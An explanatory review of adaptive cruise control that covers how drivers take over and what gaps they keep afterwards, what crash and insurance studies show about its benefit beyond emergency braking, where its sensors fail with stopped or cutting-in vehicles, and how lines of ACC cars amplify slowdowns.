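The early ACC systems in Dutch field tests braked only gently and did not work below 30 km/h, so drivers had to take over in queues. Varotto, Hoogendoorn and colleagues reviewed those tests in *Empirical Longitudinal Driving Behaviour in case of Authority Transitions* and reported that drivers also chose to switch ACC off in dense traffic to follow more closely. This is worrying because they gave up the longer gap when they were most likely to need it.

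Drivers also had more harmless reasons, such as adjusting their speed before changing lanes, making room for a merging car, or braking to avoid illegally passing a slower car on its right.

Newer systems that work down to standstill remove the low-speed problem but not the other reasons for switching ACC off. Varotto, Farah and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptations in driver behaviour characteristics during control transitions*, studied such a system in a BMW 5 Series on the A99 motorway near Munich. Twenty-three BMW employees each drove 35.5 km at rush hour, using ACC whenever they thought it appropriate.

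The drivers took over 326 times, or about once every 2.5 km. They pressed the accelerator 207 times, the brake 100 times and the off button 19 times. One driver overrode the system 43 times, while at least one never did. In related research by the same group, drivers tended to deactivate ACC when approaching a slower vehicle, leaving the motorway, nearing a slip road or expecting another car to cut in. They tended to override it within a few seconds of switching it on, or when it was slowing the car.

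The BMW's system switched itself off another 52 times, in 42 cases because the car had stood still for more than three seconds. Only two takeover requests occurred because a car had cut in and the system's braking limit of 3 m/s² was not enough. Most of the handovers on these trips were therefore routine decisions by the driver. These counts don't measure how well drivers cope with the rare urgent ones.

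### The first few seconds afterwards

The Munich drivers slowed down after deactivating ACC, usually because they had switched it off by pressing the brake. In light and heavy traffic, they also ended up closer to the lead vehicle.

| Traffic | Speed after deactivation | Distance to the lead vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Fell from 126 to 105 km/h in 8 seconds | Fell from 48.6 to 40.9 m |
| Medium | Fell from 102 to 83 km/h in 9 seconds | No significant change |
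| Heavy | Fell from 44 to 34 km/h in 4 seconds | Fell from 22.8 to 17.6 m |

The time gap stayed about the same, so the shorter distances are less of a concern than they seem. In heavy traffic, speed and distance both fell by about 23%, which left the time gap at roughly 1.9 seconds. In light traffic, it stayed at about 1.4 seconds. These time gaps are approximate because Varotto and colleagues modelled speed and distance separately, and the two did not settle at the same moment.

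The drivers may not have chosen to move closer. In light traffic, they were already closing on the lead vehicle at 14 km/h when they switched ACC off. At that speed, the gap shrinks by nearly 8 m in two seconds, which is about the entire drop in the table. It might have shrunk by some of that distance even if they had left ACC on.

In Dutch road data, the time gap shortened after adaptive cruise control was switched off. Varotto and colleagues cite research by Pauwelussen and co-authors, who compared the ten seconds before each deactivation with the ten seconds after it. The average time gap fell from 1.79 to 1.40 seconds, and average acceleration went from almost zero to −0.40 m/s². The cars used older systems that did not work at low speed.

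A loss of 0.39 seconds is roughly twice what drivers gained from ACC in the Dutch freeway study. However, it covers only ten seconds at a time, and the Pauwelussen analysis did not account for traffic density or for drivers who switched ACC back on within those ten seconds. Drivers often do this; in Munich, ten seconds after a deactivation, the system was controlling the car again, or the driver was overriding it, in 29% of cases.

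Overriding ACC had a milder effect in Munich. Speed rose by 1 to 7 km/h, depending on the traffic. The distance to the lead vehicle grew slightly in light and heavy traffic, probably because that vehicle was often pulling away. Drivers in Munich seem to have used the accelerator mainly to keep up when ACC was slow to respond, rather than to close the gap, as many drivers did in the US field test.

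When ACC switches off by itself, the gap can grow. In a simulator experiment by Varotto and colleagues, 67 people drove on a virtual motorway in light traffic. In one group, ACC kept a fixed setting of 1.5 seconds until the researchers simulated a sensor failure, which made the car slow down and display a warning. Drivers took a median of 3.85 seconds to press the accelerator, and by then the car had slowed by 18 km/h. Their average time gap was 1.3 seconds on the stretch before the failure and 2.1 seconds on the stretch where it occurred. Much of that increase came from how the researchers programmed the failure, so it is weak evidence of the gap drivers prefer.

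Drivers often switch ACC off by braking, which also makes it harder to compare hard braking with and without ACC. LeBlanc and colleagues found that the odds of braking harder than 2.6 m/s² on motorways were 27% to 41% lower with ACC alone than in manual driving, depending on the type of vehicle. But if a driver using ACC sees trouble ahead and brakes hard, the system switches off, and researchers may count the braking as manual. LeBlanc and colleagues found a similar result for Super Cruise, but they compared only stretches of continuous use, which leaves out any braking that ended a stretch.

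In the five seconds after Super Cruise disengaged, the odds of hard braking were 2.2 times those in matched driving when the system had asked the driver to take over and there was no motorway exit nearby. This estimate allows for the milder braking that usually accompanies a handover. The data did not distinguish braking by the driver from braking by the car, and nobody has published a similar analysis for ACC alone.

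### Do drivers follow more closely after using it?

Drivers who get used to following another vehicle closely without incident might keep a shorter gap once they are driving themselves. Louw, Goncalves and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Do drivers change their manual car-following behaviour after automated car-following?*, using a simulator of city roads with a 40 mph limit. The car did all the driving for about five minutes at a time, staying either 0.5 or 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead. Half the participants could look around freely, and the other half worked on a touchscreen puzzle.

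The 28 drivers in the analysis kept an average time gap of 3.78 seconds before they experienced the automation and about 2.7 seconds afterwards. The gap fell by 1.25 seconds after automation that kept a short gap and by 0.9 seconds after automation that kept a long one. The drop was also larger when the lead vehicle was still there as the driver took over. The puzzle made no difference, so drivers apparently did not need to watch the automated gap closely to be influenced by it. Drivers were poor judges of whether their own behaviour had changed.

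The overall drop is less convincing than the difference between the two settings. Everyone did the manual baseline first, and no comparison group drove manually throughout, so drivers may have followed more closely because they had got used to the simulator. Louw and colleagues acknowledge that the first gaps were unusually long. Practice can't easily explain the extra 0.35-second drop after the shorter setting, because the researchers varied the order of the two settings. Even after the shorter setting, the average gap was still around 2.5 seconds, longer than the two-second rule requires.

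An earlier German simulator experiment did include a group that drove manually throughout. The other drivers travelled 33 km in an automated convoy, 0.3 seconds behind the car in front. Their average time gap in manual driving fell from 2.7 seconds before the convoy to 2.1 seconds after it. It took about 10 km to recover. Gaps in the manual group grew longer over the journey, so time at the wheel does not explain the drop. But the two groups drove in different simulators at different universities, which weakens the comparison.

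These results apply only partly to ACC. The ISO standard rules out settings as short as 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. The cars in both experiments also steered themselves, whereas a driver using ACC alone still steers and has more reason to keep watching the road. The 1.5-second condition in the Louw experiment is the closest match to ordinary ACC, but it had no manual comparison group, so it can't show how much of the 0.9-second drop came from the automation.

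Louw and colleagues cite the Munich study as evidence of the same pattern with ACC. That study covered only the ten seconds before and after each handover, when drivers were often closing in on a slower car, so it can't show whether ACC had changed their habits.

The Dutch study of ten BMW and Tesla drivers is a better check, though a rough one. When driving manually, they followed at short gaps slightly less often once they had the systems than in the month before, so there is no sign that using ACC led them to follow more closely. Ten drivers are too few to rule out a small effect, and the counts would not reveal a brief one just after drivers took back control.

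If drivers do get used to the system's gap, they could end up following more closely or less closely than before, depending on the gap they usually keep. The simulator drivers started with gaps of around 3 seconds or more, so any automated gap they experienced was shorter than their own. Many motorway drivers start at about one second. After an hour at 1.5 or 2 seconds, their old gap might feel uncomfortably short, though none of these experiments tested that.

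## Does it prevent rear-end crashes beyond what emergency braking prevents?

The crash and insurance studies described here leave it unclear whether ACC prevents rear-end crashes that AEB would have missed. In the most direct estimate, from police reports on one Nissan model, cars with both systems had 10% fewer rear-end crashes on motorways than cars with AEB alone, with a margin of error from 31% fewer to 18% more. Studies of BMWs and Volvos found much larger reductions, but on those cars ACC came with better emergency braking.

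### What emergency braking leaves over

The baseline comes from *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), by the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), a group of car makers and US government bodies that pool their data. PARTS researchers matched the build records of 98 million vehicles, from nine manufacturers and model years 2015 to 2023, with police reports from 16 states. They estimated how much less often cars with automatic emergency braking (AEB) ran into the vehicle ahead. All the cars with AEB also had forward collision warning (FCW), so the figures cover the two systems together.

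| Rear-end crashes | Reduction with AEB | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49.1% | 48.5 to 49.7% |
| With a moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8 to 56.8% |
| With a serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 36.2 to 46.9% |

The 95% interval is roughly the range of true values that fit the data. It is narrow here because the study covered more than 580,000 cars that had hit the vehicle in front. With AEB, about half of all rear-end crashes still happen, as do 58% of those that kill or seriously injure someone, so many remain for ACC to prevent.

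PARTS had no mileage figures, so it estimated how much each group of cars was out in traffic from how often other drivers hit them from behind, assuming that AEB doesn't affect those crashes. Suppose other drivers rear-end 1,000 cars with AEB and 1,000 without it. If the group without AEB hits 1,000 vehicles ahead in the same period and the group with AEB hits 509, the reduction is 49.1%. The real calculation also adjusts for the driver's age, the weather, the speed limit and many other factors.

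This method would be harder to use for ACC because ACC may change how often a car gets hit from behind. A car that slows early and gently gives the driver behind more time to react, but when a line of ACC cars amplifies each slowdown, drivers at the back have less time.

PARTS neither estimated the effect of ACC nor adjusted for it. Many cars with AEB also have ACC, so if ACC prevents some rear-end crashes, the 49.1% already includes part of that benefit. The overlap can be large. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, analyses insurance claims. Its *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025) covers one of the brands in the PARTS data. Cars with AEB made up 61% of the insured time, and cars with ACC made up 48%. Mazda did not sell ACC without AEB, so about four fifths of the insured time for cars with AEB was for cars that also had ACC.

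The distortion is probably small. If four fifths of the AEB cars had ACC, and ACC cut their rear-end crashes by a further 10%, AEB's own effect would be about 45% instead of 49%.

Cicchino notes that AEB works less well at high speeds and when the vehicle ahead is a motorcycle or a lorry. ACC might prevent some emergencies in these situations because it controls the gap continuously. But it uses similar sensors with the same weaknesses, so a radar that detects a motorcycle too late for AEB may also detect it too late for ACC. Any extra benefit is therefore more likely to come from the longer gap.

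### Nissan Rogues on motorways

Cicchino's study is the most useful here because it looks only at the relevant crashes on the relevant roads. It covers Nissan Rogue SUVs from model years 2017 to 2019, and Nissan told the researchers which systems each car had. Cicchino used police reports from 17 states between 2013 and 2022 to count crashes in which the front of a Rogue hit the back of another vehicle, and used odometer readings to determine the miles driven.

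| Equipment | Crashes on limited-access roads | Per 100 million miles | Rate ratio against no system (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these systems | 525 | 15.9 | 1 |
| FCW and AEB | 422 | 11.7 | 0.51 (0.36 to 0.71) |
| FCW, AEB and ACC | 107 | 10.7 | 0.46 (0.31 to 0.67) |
| FCW, AEB and partial driving automation | 73 | 8.9 | 0.38 (0.24 to 0.59) |

The partial driving automation system is Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, which adds lane centring to ACC. The rate ratios are adjusted for state, model year and the driver's age and sex.

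Nearly all of the 54% reduction in rear-end crashes in the third row also appears in the row above, where the cars have no ACC, so ACC alone does not account for it. Of every 100 crashes that would happen without any of the systems, 51 still happen with AEB and the warning, and 46 still happen when ACC is added.

Another weakness of the comparison with unequipped cars is that it relies heavily on an adjustment for model year. AEB became standard on the Rogue in 2018, so every car without it was a 2017 model, while ProPILOT Assist was available only on the 2018 and 2019 models. The estimated reduction from AEB is 26% using the crude rates in the table and 49% using the adjusted ratio. Nearly all of the difference comes from the model-year adjustment, which rests on an uncertain estimate that 2017 Rogues had about 29% fewer crashes than 2019 Rogues with the same equipment.

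Comparing cars that all have AEB avoids most of this problem and is the relevant comparison here. The rate ratio relative to cars with FCW and AEB alone was 0.90 with ACC added (0.69 to 1.18) and 0.74 with partial driving automation (0.55 to 1.00). The crude rate ratios were almost the same, at 0.91 and 0.76.

A ratio of 0.90 is about what an effective ACC should produce. It falls within the range of 0.88 to 0.94 calculated earlier for a system that prevents 30% of rear-end crashes while engaged. But the interval reaches 1.18, so the result is also quite compatible with no effect or some harm. A study of this kind would need about 13 times as much data to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 10% reduction. That would be about 1,400 crashes of Rogues with ACC, compared with the 107 Cicchino had.

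Cars with partial driving automation, which adds lane centring to ACC, had about 18% fewer rear-end crashes than cars with ACC alone. This is odd, because lane centring steers the car and should do little to stop it from running into the one ahead. Drivers might use ACC more when it comes with steering support, although there was no sign of that in the Volvo and Range Rover trial. The two groups of cars or drivers may also have differed in some other way.

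### The same cars on slow roads

Cicchino tested that possibility by repeating the analysis on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers seldom use ACC or partial driving automation. If the systems were responsible for the lower crash rate, most of the difference should have disappeared on those roads.

For partial driving automation, the reduction in rear-end crashes was larger on slow roads, where the rate ratio against forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking alone was 0.57 (0.41 to 0.80), a reduction of 43%. The system, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, can't have caused a reduction that large. In the IIHS trial, drivers of the Range Rover had adaptive cruise control on for 7% of their miles on major roads other than freeways. Even if ProPILOT Assist were on for that share of the miles on slow roads and prevented every rear-end crash while on, the ratio could fall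 only to 0.93.

Something else therefore made these Rogues less likely to hit the car in front, presumably on motorways too, but Cicchino could not identify it. Better headlights probably explain little of the difference, because a driver can see the tail lights of the car ahead even with poor headlights. They are a good explanation for a similar pattern in crashes where the Rogue left its lane. According to IIHS (2024), the basic headlights on these cars were rated poor, and cars with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better ones. The difference in lane-departure crashes was also largest after dark.

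Differences between drivers are a likelier cause. ProPILOT Assist was an optional extra, and people who bought it may be more careful or have different routines. Cicchino's model adjusts for age and sex. On motorways, drivers under 25 had about 2.5 times the rear-end crash rate of those aged 25 to 64, and men had 1.4 times the rate of women. Caution, commuting patterns and phone use could matter as much, but the data don't include them.

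Cicchino also had to divide the crashes on each type of road by the miles driven on all roads, because odometers don't show where a car was driven. If owners of ProPILOT Assist do a larger share of their driving on motorways than other owners do, they will have more motorway crashes per mile of total driving, and fewer on slow roads, even if the system has no effect.

Suppose these owners have 38% fewer rear-end crashes per mile on every type of road, for reasons unrelated to the system. Suppose also that they do 36% of their driving on motorways, compared with 30% for other Rogue owners, and that both groups drive the same share of their remaining miles on slow roads. The study would then find the ratios it published, 0.62 × 36/30 = 0.74 on motorways and 0.62 × 64/70 = 0.57 on slow roads, even though the system had no effect.

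The same figures are consistent with a benefit under slightly different assumptions. If the owners did 40% of their driving on motorways, the published ratios would imply that the system cut motorway rear-end crashes by about 17%. If they did 30%, like everyone else, the ratios would imply a 30% increase. The slow-road check therefore removes the evidence that partial driving automation prevented these crashes, but it doesn't show that the automation failed to prevent them.

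The figures for ACC without lane centring are more encouraging. On slow roads, Rogues with ACC had 12.1 rear-end crashes per 100 million miles, almost the same as the 12.0 for those with only FCW and AEB. On motorways, the rates were 10.7 with ACC and 11.7 without, a modest gain. A working ACC should produce this pattern, since drivers use it on motorways but not on slow roads.

Dividing one comparison by the other gives a rough estimate of (107/422) ÷ (121/432) = 0.91, which does not depend on mileage or on how careful ACC buyers are in general. The 95% interval is about 0.68 to 1.21 if crashes occur independently. The estimate is only weak evidence. It is not adjusted for age, state or model year, and a difference in the amount of motorway driving would still distort it.

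### Insurance claims for three brands

Insurance data cover many more cars but contain less detail about each crash. HLDI looks mainly at property damage liability claims, which pay for damage the insured driver does to other people's vehicles and property. Hitting the car in front normally leads to such a claim, but so do many other mistakes, including bumps in car parks, and the data do not separate rear-end crashes from the rest.

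| Cars | Change in claims with FCW and AEB | Change in the group that also had ACC | What else that group had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazda | −13% | −16% | Lane departure warning and high beam assist |
| BMW and Mini, 2013–17 | −13% | −25% | More capable AEB |
| Nissan Rogue, 2017–19 | −8% | No further reduction | |

All the changes are relative to cars with none of the systems.

The Mazda result amounts to about 3% fewer claims for the cars with ACC than for those with AEB and a warning only. Lane departure warning and high beam assist probably did little to prevent rear-end crashes, but the other Mazda bundles suggest that a difference this small is weak evidence that ACC prevented them. When Mazda added lane departure prevention, which should also have little effect on rear-end crashes, the reduction in claims went from 16% to 19%. When it added an alert for tired drivers to a later bundle,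 the reduction shrank from 30% to 23%. Differences in trim level, model year and type of buyer are a more likely explanation for these changes than the added features, and they could easily produce a 3% difference as well.

Injury claims by other people against Mazda drivers fell by 9% with FCW and AEB and by 18% with the bundle that included ACC. This difference is more striking, but there are far fewer injury claims than damage claims, and its causes are uncertain for the same reasons. For BMWs, HLDI estimated a 26% reduction in injury claims with the ACC bundle, with an interval from 49% fewer claims to 7% more.

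The BMW result for property damage appears to be the best insurance evidence for ACC. In HLDI's *2013–17 BMW collision avoidance features* (2021), the reduction in claims was 12.8% for cars with FCW and AEB and 24.7% for cars that also had ACC, so the cars with ACC had 14% fewer claims than those with only FCW and AEB. Cars with this combination made up less than 1% of the insured time, and the interval around 24.7% ran from 13.0% to 34.8%. A more common package that also had lane centring and a cross-traffic warning showed almost the same reduction (25.0%) with a much narrower interval (21.0% to 28.8%). Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the extra drop.

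The explanation is probably that BMW's AEB was better on cars with ACC, as Cicchino found. On some models, AEB worked only up to 35 mph on cars without ACC but at any speed on cars with it. HLDI also describes one version for city speeds and another that covered highway speeds too. Since nobody could separate the effect of ACC from that of the better AEB, Cicchino left BMW's rear-end crashes out of the police-report study.

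The size of the drop also suggests that ACC didn't cause it. By the earlier estimate, a perfect ACC used as much as the Range Rover drivers used theirs could prevent roughly 2% of all police-reported crashes in addition to those AEB prevents. Property damage claims may include a larger share of rear-end crashes than police reports do, but a 14% drop is still far more than a system that is off most of the time could produce. Emergency braking that works as well at 60 mph as at 30 is a more plausible cause because it is always on.

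The Nissan Rogue's AEB did not differ systematically between cars with and without ProPILOT Assist. HLDI found no additional reduction in claims from either ACC or ProPILOT Assist on the Rogue, whereas BMWs with ACC had shown one.

HLDI's result for the Rogue is hard to reconcile with Cicchino's. If owners of ProPILOT Assist had 26% fewer rear-end crashes on motorways and 43% fewer on slow roads, the difference should have shown up in their insurance claims. One possible explanation, which neither study tested, is that these owners drive more. HLDI calculates claims per year of insurance and Cicchino calculated crashes per mile, so owners who drive a lot could have an ordinary number of crashes per year but a low number per mile. They would probably also do more of their driving on motorways, which would fit the pattern in the police reports.

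### Where the 38% for Volvo comes from

Volvos with a package of collision warning, automatic braking and ACC are widely reported to have 38% fewer rear-end crashes. The figure comes from a 2015 conference paper by Isaksson-Hellman and Lindman, *Evaluation of Rear-End Collision Avoidance Technologies based on Real World Crash Data*. One author worked for a Swedish insurer and the other for Volvo.

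The study used Swedish insurance claims from 2012 to 2014, which described each collision in enough detail to identify the cars that had run into the vehicle ahead. Cars with the optional package had 2.5 such crashes per 1,000 insured years, and cars without it had 4.0. The difference of 1.5 (interval 0.7 to 2.4) is unlikely to be due to chance, although the lower rate is based on only about 60 crashes.

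All the cars in this comparison, with or without the package, had a separate emergency braking system for low speeds, which worked up to 30 km/h in its first version and 50 km/h in its second. The 38% is therefore a benefit beyond that of low-speed AEB. But the package also included warnings and automatic braking for higher speeds, and the comparison can't separate their effects from that of ACC.

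The results for successive versions of the package give a better idea of what was doing the work. Every version included ACC.

| Version of the package | Braking in an emergency | Did all the cars have low-speed AEB? | Change in rear-end crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2007–08 | Warning and support for the driver's own braking | No | About −10%, not significant |
| Second, 2008–11 | Automatic, up to 5 m/s² | No | −38%, significant only at the 90% level |
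| Second, 2008–11 | Automatic, up to 5 m/s² | Yes | None |
| Third, 2012–14 | Automatic, up to 10 m/s² | Yes | −45% |

On cars without low-speed AEB, the estimated benefit rose from about 10% to 38% when the package began to brake automatically and to react to stationary vehicles. On cars with low-speed AEB, it rose from zero to 45% when the maximum automatic braking doubled. Isaksson-Hellman and Lindman attribute these increases to improvements in the warning and braking functions, and mention no change in ACC that could account for them.

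The first version is the closest to ACC without AEB, but its estimated 10% reduction in crashes is the least certain result. Few cars had it, and the interval for the difference runs from 2.8 more crashes per 1,000 insured years to 3.7 fewer. The estimate of zero difference for the second version is nearly as imprecise, with a margin of 1.6 crashes per 1,000 insured years either way, when cars without the package typically had about 4. So the Volvo data don't rule out a real contribution from ACC that is too small for them to detect.

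ACC cannot explain the whole 38% reduction in rear-end crashes. Even if it prevented every such crash while it was on, it would have to be on when 38% of them would otherwise have happened. The claims came from all kinds of roads, including town streets, where drivers rarely use ACC.

As in the US studies, the buyers were a minority who chose to pay for the package, which was on 2% of new cars in 2006 and about 15% in 2014. Isaksson-Hellman and Lindman acknowledge that buyers may have been more concerned about safety than other owners, or may have changed how they drove because they relied on the system. They also calculated crashes per insured year rather than per mile. If ACC buyers drove farther than other owners, which seems plausible for a motorway feature, the true benefit per mile was larger than 38%.

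### Super Cruise and Autopilot

GM's Super Cruise should be a good candidate for a measurable effect, since it works only on roads GM has approved. In a 2022 study, Leslie and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared rear-end and lane-departure crashes on limited-access highways for GM vehicles with and without Super Cruise. According to Cicchino, they did not report meaningful differences in risk.

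This is little evidence about ACC on its own, because a car without Super Cruise may still have ACC. It is also not strong evidence against Super Cruise, because drivers in the large telematics study had it engaged for 18% of their motorway distance. If it prevented half of all rear-end crashes while it was on, and crashes were spread evenly over the miles driven, equipped cars would have only 9% fewer rear-end crashes, a difference that is easy to miss.

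Manufacturers that record when a system is engaged can avoid this dilution by comparing crash rates with the system on and off. Tesla publishes such figures for Autopilot, its partial driving automation system. But drivers mostly use these systems on motorways, which are safer per mile than other roads even with the system off.

Comparing crash rates with a system on and off can be very misleading if people use it mostly on interstates. On the US figures given earlier, the crash rate per mile on interstates is about a third of the rate elsewhere. A system that did nothing, used only on interstates, would therefore appear to reduce crashes by 68% compared with driving on other roads. In a 2024 analysis cited by Cicchino, Goodall adjusted Tesla's figures for the amount of freeway driving and found a smaller difference between crash rates with and without Autopilot than Tesla had reported.

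The comparison has to adjust for traffic as well as road type, because drivers use ACC more in free-flowing traffic. As with hard braking, a crash may be counted as manual if the driver braked just before it, because braking switches ACC off. To avoid this, the record has to cover the time before the crash as well as the moment of impact.

### How large a benefit could the studies have missed?

A finding of "no additional benefit" in insurance claims is almost no evidence of whether ACC works. By the earlier calculation, the interstate rear-end crashes that AEB doesn't prevent are at most about 3% of all police-reported crashes in the US, so an ACC that cut them by 10% would prevent at most about 0.3% of the total. It would probably prevent an even smaller share of insurance claims, which include more minor bumps on slow roads.

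HLDI can't detect a change that small. For Mazda owners' claims for damage to their own cars, the interval for the bundle with ACC ran from a 2.1% to a 5.3% reduction, a range about ten times as wide as the effect in question. A similar benefit on other roads would make little difference to this. HLDI's finding that ACC added nothing on the Rogue is consistent with ACC preventing a tenth of the remaining rear-end crashes or none of them.

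HLDI points out that most drivers leave their safety systems switched on, which is reassuring for AEB but not for ACC.

A study showing that ACC has no extra benefit would need an interval close to 1.00 on both sides, such as 0.97 to 1.03, for motorway crashes among cars with the same AEB. Cicchino's interval of 0.69 to 1.18 is much too wide. It does make a very large benefit unlikely, but low use already did, because if drivers have ACC on for 20% of their motorway miles, even a perfect system could lower the ratio only to about 0.80.

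The age of the cars adds to the doubt. The Nissans and BMWs date from 2013 to 2019, and Cicchino notes that both companies have since replaced those early designs. Newer versions may keep the gap better, but emergency braking has improved too. PARTS estimates that AEB cut rear-end crashes by 45.5% on models from 2015 to 2017 and by 51.6% on those from 2021 to 2023. The newer AEB leaves about 11% fewer crashes for ACC to prevent, so a better ACC would not necessarily prevent more crashes than the older one did.

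Simple comparisons may also become harder if ACC becomes standard on most models, because there will soon be few similar cars without it. PARTS had this problem with AEB: so few cars from 2020 onwards lacked it that the researchers had to make a special correction to avoid crediting AEB with the general improvement in newer cars.

IIHS president David Harkey called partial driving automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". That is a sensible default for a buyer deciding whether to pay extra for safety, or for a regulator deciding whether to reward the feature. Cicchino's statement that there is no convincing evidence of a safety benefit is closer to the data. Unlike heated seats, ACC changes how closely people follow the car ahead, so a small benefit on motorways is still a reasonable guess.

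## In which situations can the system not keep the distance by itself?

ACC can fail because it doesn't treat the object ahead as a vehicle to follow, or because it responds but can't slow the car soon enough or hard enough. It is more dangerous when ACC doesn't respond at all, because the car continues at its set speed and the driver gets no cue.

Most published lists of these limits come from owner's manuals. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement*, reviewed the manuals of 12 car makers and picked four ACC limits to teach drivers: motorcycles, cars cutting in, lead vehicles braking hard, and stationary vehicles. Manuals describe what might go wrong but not how often, so crash investigations and track measurements are better evidence.

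### Stopped and very slow vehicles

Radar measures closing speed directly, from the change in frequency of the reflected wave. If a car is travelling at 30 m/s, its radar measures a closing speed of 30 m/s for a stopped car ahead, and the same for road signs, bridges and barriers. Closing speed therefore distinguishes a moving vehicle from these fixed objects, but not a stopped one.

Position could distinguish a stopped car from a sign or bridge, but radar measures angles less precisely than distance. At 150 m, an error of one degree shifts an object sideways by 2.6 m, which can make a roadside sign appear to be in the lane. A bridge 5 m above the road at that distance is less than two degrees above the horizontal. Designers therefore tended to make radar-based systems ignore objects that had never moved, so that cars would not brake for bridges.

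Cameras help because they can recognise the shape of a car, and many systems now combine the two sensors. Ford's is unusually well documented. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two fatal crashes involving it. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), Ford's ACC can slow for a stationary vehicle at lower speeds but does not respond to one above 65 mph. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) puts the threshold at 62 mph. Ford set this limit because false detections become more likely at long range, and braking unnecessarily could endanger the traffic behind.

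ACC needs a long sensor range because it brakes gently. If its braking is limited to 3.5 m/s² and starts after a one-second delay, a car needs about 93 m to stop from 80 km/h and about 160 m from 108 km/h. At higher speeds, the system has to recognise obstacles from farther away, where its sensors are less reliable.

Ford's definition of "stationary" covers only vehicles that the sensors have never registered as moving. The restriction therefore applies to the back of a queue that had stopped before the sensors detected it, but not to a lead vehicle that slows to a halt while ACC is tracking it. A driver who has seen ACC handle a stopping lead vehicle hundreds of times may reasonably expect it to handle a stopped queue too.

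NHTSA found a pattern of complaints from Ford and Lincoln owners that ACC had failed to detect or respond to a stopped or slow-moving vehicle. Owners often added that they had not expected this and had to brake hard. The agency collected 2,004 non-crash reports and 32 crashes from about 2.5 million vehicles, but it did not say how many of the reports concerned this problem, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

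### A lead vehicle that moves aside

A stopped vehicle is even harder for ACC to handle when the lead vehicle hides it. If the lead driver changes lane at the last moment, ACC loses the vehicle it was following. Unless it responds to the stopped vehicle, it won't slow down and may even speed up towards the set speed.

Suppose a car using ACC is travelling at 30 m/s when the lead vehicle moves out of the lane, revealing a stopped vehicle three seconds (90 m) ahead. Even if ACC recognised the stopped vehicle at once and braked at 3.5 m/s² with no delay, the car would hit it at about 59 km/h.

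Each extra second of time gap gives the driver one more second of warning, but only if they are watching the road. If the lead driver swerves one second before reaching the obstacle, a follower at the same speed has roughly two seconds left with a one-second gap and three with a two-second gap.

### Track tests stop short of motorway speed

The main test programmes have assessed how FCW and AEB respond to a stopped vehicle for about a decade. The top speeds that NTSB lists are well below what people drive on a motorway:

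| Test or rule | Top speed with a stopped vehicle ahead |
|---|---|
| US New Car Assessment Program | 45 mph for the warning, 25 mph for AEB |
| IIHS, earlier protocol | 25 mph |
| IIHS, protocol published in April 2025 | 43 mph |
| Euro NCAP, the European programme | 50 mph (80 km/h) |
| US federal standard, for most new vehicles from September 2029 | Must avoid the crash up to 62 mph and at least activate AEB up to 90 mph |

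The 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E could be measured against, or narrowly missed, the tests in the first four rows. It performed well in the tests that all three organisations were using at the time. In the two crashes that NTSB investigated, Mach-Es hit stopped vehicles at 74.7 and 72.4 mph without braking. Stopping from 75 mph takes more than twice the distance it takes from 50 mph, so a good result at 50 mph is weak evidence of how the system will perform at 75 mph.

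Euro NCAP also tests ACC itself, including cases where the lead vehicle moves aside two or three seconds before the test car would hit the next one. But the test car travels at no more than 90 km/h (56 mph), and the next vehicle is moving, which makes it easier for radar to handle than a stopped one.

The federal standard would partly cover the missing speeds. Above 62 mph, it requires AEB to activate but sets no minimum speed reduction. In an NTSB example, a car that can just stop in time from 62 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph if it began braking at the same point from 74 mph. According to research NTSB cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% for an impact at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph. Late emergency braking could therefore save lives even when it can't prevent the crash.

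### Hard braking and cars that cut in

When the lead vehicle brakes harder than ACC's braking limit, ACC still brakes, which can make the situation look under control. In the earlier example, two cars travel at 30 m/s with a 1.5-second gap, and the lead car brakes to a halt at 6 m/s². Suppose the following car's ACC responds after one second and brakes at 3.5 m/s². Two seconds after the lead car starts braking, the driver behind can feel the car slowing and the gap is still 35 m. At 4.9 seconds, the car hits the lead vehicle at a closing speed of about 56 km/h, unless AEB or the driver adds braking.

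A car cutting in takes away the gap before the controller can respond. ACC has to identify which lane each vehicle is in, and according to Zhang and colleagues it may not detect a car from the next lane until that car has moved over completely. The driver can see the car's indicator and its front wheel crossing the line before ACC responds.

Once ACC responds, braking more gently is more comfortable but takes longer to restore the following distance. Suppose a car cuts in 15 m ahead at 30 m/s, when the target distance is 48 m. The simple control law described earlier, with the same invented gains, then requires braking at 3.3 m/s² even if both cars are travelling at the same speed. That is close to the braking limit and would feel harsh in ordinary traffic. A gentler controller leaves the car at a half-second gap for longer. If the other car is also 5 m/s slower, the required braking rises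 to 6.3 m/s², which is more than ACC can apply.

### How a line of ACC cars amplifies a slowdown

In tests on the AstaZero track, Makridis, Ciuffo and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre measured response times of 1.7 to 2.5 seconds. A delay that long makes each car in a line slow more than the one ahead.

Suppose the lead vehicle slows by 5 m/s, and an ACC car with a time gap of 1.5 seconds copies it exactly, but two seconds late. During the delay, the distance shrinks by 10 m. At the new speed, the target distance is only 7.5 m shorter than before, so the car is now 2.5 m too close. To recover, it has to drop below the lead vehicle's speed, for example by 1 m/s for 2.5 seconds. The next car back therefore faces a slowdown of 6 m/s instead of 5.

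A real controller corrects errors continuously instead of copying. Lee and Lee derive how much a repeated rise and fall in speed grows from one car to the next. For identical cars using the earlier control law, and with acceleration matching the command once it settles, the growth factor G is given by

G² = (k₁² + k₂²ω²) / [(k₁ − ω²)² + ω²(k₁T + k₂ − τω²)²]

ω is 2π divided by the duration in seconds of one rise and fall in speed, T is the time gap, and τ is the time in seconds the car takes to reach 63% of the requested acceleration. If G is above 1, each car's speed varies more than that of the car in front.

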